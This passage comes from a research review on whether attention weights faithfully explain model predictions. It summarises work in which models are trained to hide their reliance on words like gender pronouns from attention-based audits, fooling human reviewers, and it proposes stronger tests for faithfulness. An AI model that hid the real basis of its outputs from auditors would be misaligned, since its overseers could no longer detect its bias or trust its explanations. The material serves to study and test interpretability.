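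This happens more easily on some tasks than on others. On Diabetes, this setting reduced the adversary's F1, although a milder one kept it at 0.775 with a distance of 0.409. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method did not produce different attention on question answering and inference between sentences. Learned attention also cannot explain much if the model performs about as well without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped a news dataset for this reason, since uniform attention scored 0.960 on it, against 0.964 for learned attention.

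Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights at least rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the prediction, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and reran the final classification step. Some of their models mixed information across words before the attention layer, using recurrent networks or convolutions, and others did not.

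Removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. However, in the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 per cent of cases. Removing vectors in descending order of attention weight often changed the class after fewer removals than a random order did. But in ten of the 16 models that combined information across words before attention, ranking the vectors by gradient required fewer removals than ranking them by attention for more than half of the texts.

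None of these three studies tested a transformer. In their classifiers, all information about the text had to pass through the attention layer under study. A transformer has many heads and a residual stream that carries information around them, so one head's weights could matter even less.

### Training attention to hide the words a model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little attention on words that they needed for the task. They added this penalty to the ordinary loss:

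penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

If half of the attention is on forbidden words, the penalty is 0.69λ. At 1 per cent, it is only 0.01λ.

They chose tasks for which they knew that certain words mattered. In one, the model tells physicians from surgeons by their biographies, and the researchers had reduced the number of female surgeons and male physicians so that gender would be a useful clue. In another, pronouns alone determine the gender label. A third adds an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and forbids attention to the review itself. The last predicts graduate admissions from reference letters, and forbids attention to the applicant's rank and percentile. These are percentages for bi-LSTMs, with λ at 0.1 for the penalised models:

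| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: weight on the words | Penalised model: accuracy | Penalised model: weight on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| Sentiment | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| Reference letters | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 76.9 | 3.9 |

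The gender model still used the pronouns, since no model could reach perfect accuracy without them, but it put very little attention on them. On sentiment, training the model to keep attention off the evidence lowered accuracy by 16 points, so Pruthi and colleagues' description of the drop as surprisingly small does not fit every task. Keeping attention off a whole review is probably harder than keeping it off a few pronouns.

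A bi-LSTM can predict accurately with little attention on the pronouns because its recurrent connections can carry information from a pronoun to its neighbours. But a model with no mixing between words also reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on the gender task, with 0.8 per cent of its attention on the pronouns. Models that cannot move information between words tend to learn larger vectors for the forbidden words, which makes up for the small attention weights.

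Pruthi and colleagues extended the method to BERT and blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words, so that only the classification token could attend to both. In one version, they penalised the head with the most attention on forbidden words, in case an auditor checked every head separately. In a human study, people who saw the manipulated attention maps were convinced that heavily biased models for predicting occupations were not using gender.

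This result matters for any method that trains attention to look right. In the penalty, 1 minus the weight on forbidden words is the weight on permitted ones. If only one word is permitted, the penalty becomes −λ log(weight on that word), the same supervision penalty that trained LISA's head to find a grammatical parent. The formula can therefore produce a head whose weights show what the prediction depends on or one whose weights are misleading, depending on what the rest of the network learns.

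Supervised Rational Attention uses squared differences instead, but it also moves weight onto chosen words and off all the others. Suppose a hate speech classifier relies on the name of a social group, while the annotators marked only the insults. The alignment loss pushes attention off the group's name even if the model still uses it. The highlights would then hide the bias an auditor is looking for, even though nobody intended to deceive.

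### What bracket languages show about readable patterns

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied Dyck languages, whose structure people understand completely. In a Dyck language, every opening bracket has a correctly nested closing bracket of the same type, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A bounded version limits the depth of nesting. A program must find the last unmatched opening bracket to know which closing bracket may come next. A readable attention pattern would put its weight on that opening bracket.

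They proved that a two-layer transformer can predict perfectly with very different patterns. They assume that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. A matched pair makes no difference to which bracket must close next, so its two contributions to the second layer have to cancel. If they did not, inserting enough copies of the pair would drown out everything else. From this, Wen and colleagues derive a condition on the queries and keys:

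(key of opening bracket − key of its partner) · q is the same for every closing-bracket query q

The gap between the pair's two attention logits must therefore stay constant, but the logits themselves can vary. Suppose the pair's values are 3 and −6. If one position gives the pair weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the contributions are 0.6 and −0.6, which cancel. They still cancel if another position gives the pair weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Even with uniform attention, the contributions cancel if the values are equal and opposite. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention were more than 99 per cent accurate.

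They also trained ordinary two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. The models all reached at least 97 per cent accuracy but rarely learned the readable pattern. On one test input, the average squared distance between two models' attention matrices was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random matrices. Giving the models a fixed first layer that supplied only type and depth reduced the distance to 0.24, so a constraint outside the attention can make attention patterns much more consistent across models.

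A readable pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy its input, and it reached over 90 per cent accuracy. Its attention head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, as if it were tracking the nesting. Copying does not require tracking the nesting, because the residual stream already holds the right token at every position.

However, the construction that predicts perfectly puts a six-layer feed-forward network after the attention, where a standard transformer has two layers, so much of the computation happens there. The theorem also compares different models, so it does not show that one model's attention is irrelevant to its output. In the example above, replacing the weights of 0.2 and 0.1 with 0.15 each would leave 0.45 − 0.90 = −0.45, and the pair would no longer cancel. The model would need its particular attention weights even though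 a person could not recognise the task in them. Wen and colleagues likewise accept that researchers can work out the circuit of a particular model. Their results rule out inferring the algorithm from the attention pattern alone.

### The case that attention does determine the output

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that much of the apparent freedom in attention weights isn't real. A head's contribution is A T, where A is the attention matrix and T holds the values after the head's final linear map. Some changes to A leave A T the same. If a value vector has 64 entries, as in the original transformer, such changes exist for any input of more than 65 tokens.

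Efficient attention is what remains of an attention matrix A after removing the part of each row that has no effect on the head output A T. Two attention matrices that produce the same output from the same T therefore have the same efficient attention. Removing this part before comparing patterns is sensible, because a difference that cannot affect the rest of the model should not count.

They also claim that efficient attention weights are always valid, and so never negative. A small example disproves this. Take three positions with values of 0, 1 and 2, and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The efficient weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. They add up to one and give the same output, 0.03, but a negative weight is hard to read as attention, and the second position looks far more important because its weight has risen from 0.01 to 0.33.

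Their experiments used the same type of model as the earlier studies, with an encoder, one attention layer and a decoder, rather than a transformer. Replacing attention with efficient attention hardly changed the predictions, as the algebra requires. They then applied the adversarial method of Wiegreffe and Pinter and report negligible differences in efficient attention between the original model and the adversary. On one measure in their appendix, however, those differences were 0.15 to 0.70, while the predictions differed by 0.01 to 0.17. The efficient weights should not have to match anyway, because two different head outputs can lead to the same prediction and a separately trained adversary has its own value vectors.

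One test replaced the attention matrix A with 1 − A to show that different efficient attention changes the prediction. For a text of 179 tokens, the weights in each row of 1 − A add up to 178, whereas softmax weights always add up to 1. A change in the output after such a large disturbance is little evidence of how realistic alternatives would affect the prediction.

Their argument shows that a head's output depends on part of its attention, but not that the prediction depends on the head. It also suggests an advantage of fixed patterns. If a head puts all its weight on the previous token, other weights can give the same output only if that token's value is a weighted average of other tokens' values. When a softmax row has many small weights, more alternative sets of weights can give the same output.

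In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) accept that attention weights do not directly determine the output, but consider them useful as part of an explanation. One of their methods multiplies each weight by the gradient of the predicted class's score, keeping only positive gradients, and uses the result to score words. This explanation is post hoc and does not test what happens when the attention changes.

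### Ways around a constrained head

Information can bypass a constrained head through other heads or the residual stream, and the head's own value vectors can make its weights misleading. Feed-forward networks cannot move information between positions, but they can amplify a faint signal or decode a complicated one. Each constraint leaves some of these routes open:

| Constraint | Other heads | Residual stream | Value vectors | Feed-forward networks |
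|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing or masking some heads | Open | Open | Open on permitted connections | Open |
| Fixing every self-attention head | Open only through learned cross-attention | Open, over several layers | Open on permitted connections | Open |
| Supervising one head | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Steering attention toward a passage | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Gating every connection | Open where gates are open | Open, over several layers | Open where gates are open | Open |
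| Masking unselected words in every layer of a predictor | Closed to unselected words | Closed to unselected words | Closed to unselected words | Can decode which words the selector chose |
| Predicting from concept scores | Open before the concept layer | Open before the concept layer | Open before the concept layer | Open before the concept layer |
| Transformer Program | Visible in the code | Visible in the code | Visible in the code | Visible in the code |

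If information can reach the prediction without passing through the constrained attention pattern, the model may or may not use that route. The design alone cannot show that the pattern explains the prediction, so researchers have to test the trained model.

### Why deleting words is a weak test

The ERASER measures delete words without retraining the model, so a fall in its confidence may reflect lost evidence or only unfamiliar text.

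Serrano and Smith tried to avoid a similar problem inside the model. If a row has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, erasing the first leaves a total of 0.4, which makes the combined vector artificially small. To prevent this, they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25 in this example. The vector then has a more normal size, but it could still be a combination that never occurs in real texts.

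Deleting the same number of randomly chosen words is a useful baseline, because it also damages the text. The comparison is fairer if the random words have similar lengths and grammatical roles, since removing a verb does more damage than removing an adverb. Replacing words is often better than removing them, because changing "dull" to "lively" keeps the sentence natural and makes it clear how the prediction should change.

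Even a perfect deletion test would show only that the words matter, and not that the model reads them through the constrained head.

### Stronger tests

Retraining the model with a random pattern of equal sparsity shows whether the content of a pattern matters. If a readable mask gives a word six permitted connections, the random mask should also give it six, at similar distances and with the same number of connections to itself. The mask should stay the same each time the model sees a text, so that the model can adapt to it. Both versions need several training runs, because a lead of 0.2 points in accuracy means little if runs with the same mask differ by 0.3. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much attention varies without any intervention.

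Muscato and colleagues came close to this test in 2026 when they trained Supervised Rational Attention on randomly sampled words. However, they randomised only the training target, so the head could still attend to other words.

If the readable pattern wins, its content helps the model learn. This still does not explain a particular prediction, so the next step is to alter the injected head in the finished model. Strubell and colleagues did this when they swapped parses in LISA. A good alteration uses a pattern that the head could plausibly have received, such as another parse of the same sentence, and the researcher should state beforehand how the output ought to change. An equally large alteration elsewhere in the same matrix serves as a control:

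specific effect = change after altering the named connections − change after altering others

If altering the named connections lowers a class's probability by 0.30 and the control lowers it by 0.05, the specific effect is 0.25. If both lower it by 0.05, the explanation has not identified anything special. Naim and Asher's algebra is useful for confirming that an alteration changes the head's output at all.

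If disabling a head has no effect, the head may still matter, since another head may supply the same information. Wen and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that seem to disagree for this reason. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time in a finished model and found that the most important head in each layer was usually not a readable one. Voita and colleagues removed heads gradually while the others adapted, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. The first method measures what the existing model depends on, while the second finds heads that are useful when the model can reorganise, though these may no longer do what they did originally.

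Hayes and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention weights of many heads with programs at test time. Their results are good evidence that the patterns' content matters for average performance, but they did not test whether a program explains an individual prediction.

To test an explanation against a known right answer, a researcher can plant a shortcut by adding a harmless marker, such as a particular rare word, to most of the training texts in one class. Moving the marker to texts of the other class then shows whether the model has learned to rely on it. If it has, a faithful explanation should reveal the marker. Some patterns cannot pass this test. For example, a previous-token head has the same attention matrix whether or not the model uses the shortcut.

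For methods that claim to block information, the same design can measure leakage:

leakage = (accuracy under the constraint − accuracy without the marker) / (accuracy with the marker − accuracy without it)

A mask that hides the marker should give a value near 0. Applying the formula to Pruthi and colleagues' penalised bi-LSTMs gives 1 for the occupation and gender tasks and 0.41 for sentiment. Low attention weights therefore did not hide the marker at all in the first two tasks.

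Aniraj and colleagues ran a test of this kind on masks in 2025, using birds on misleading backgrounds, and found that late masking had let background information through.

This test matters most for supervised attention, because its training can hide a shortcut. A researcher could add the marker to most of the hateful training posts and leave the human rationales unchanged. The classification loss would then reward the model for using the marker, while the alignment loss would push attention away from it. If adding the marker to a harmless post made the model call it hateful, and the supervised head still highlighted other words, the highlights would omit the real reason for the prediction.
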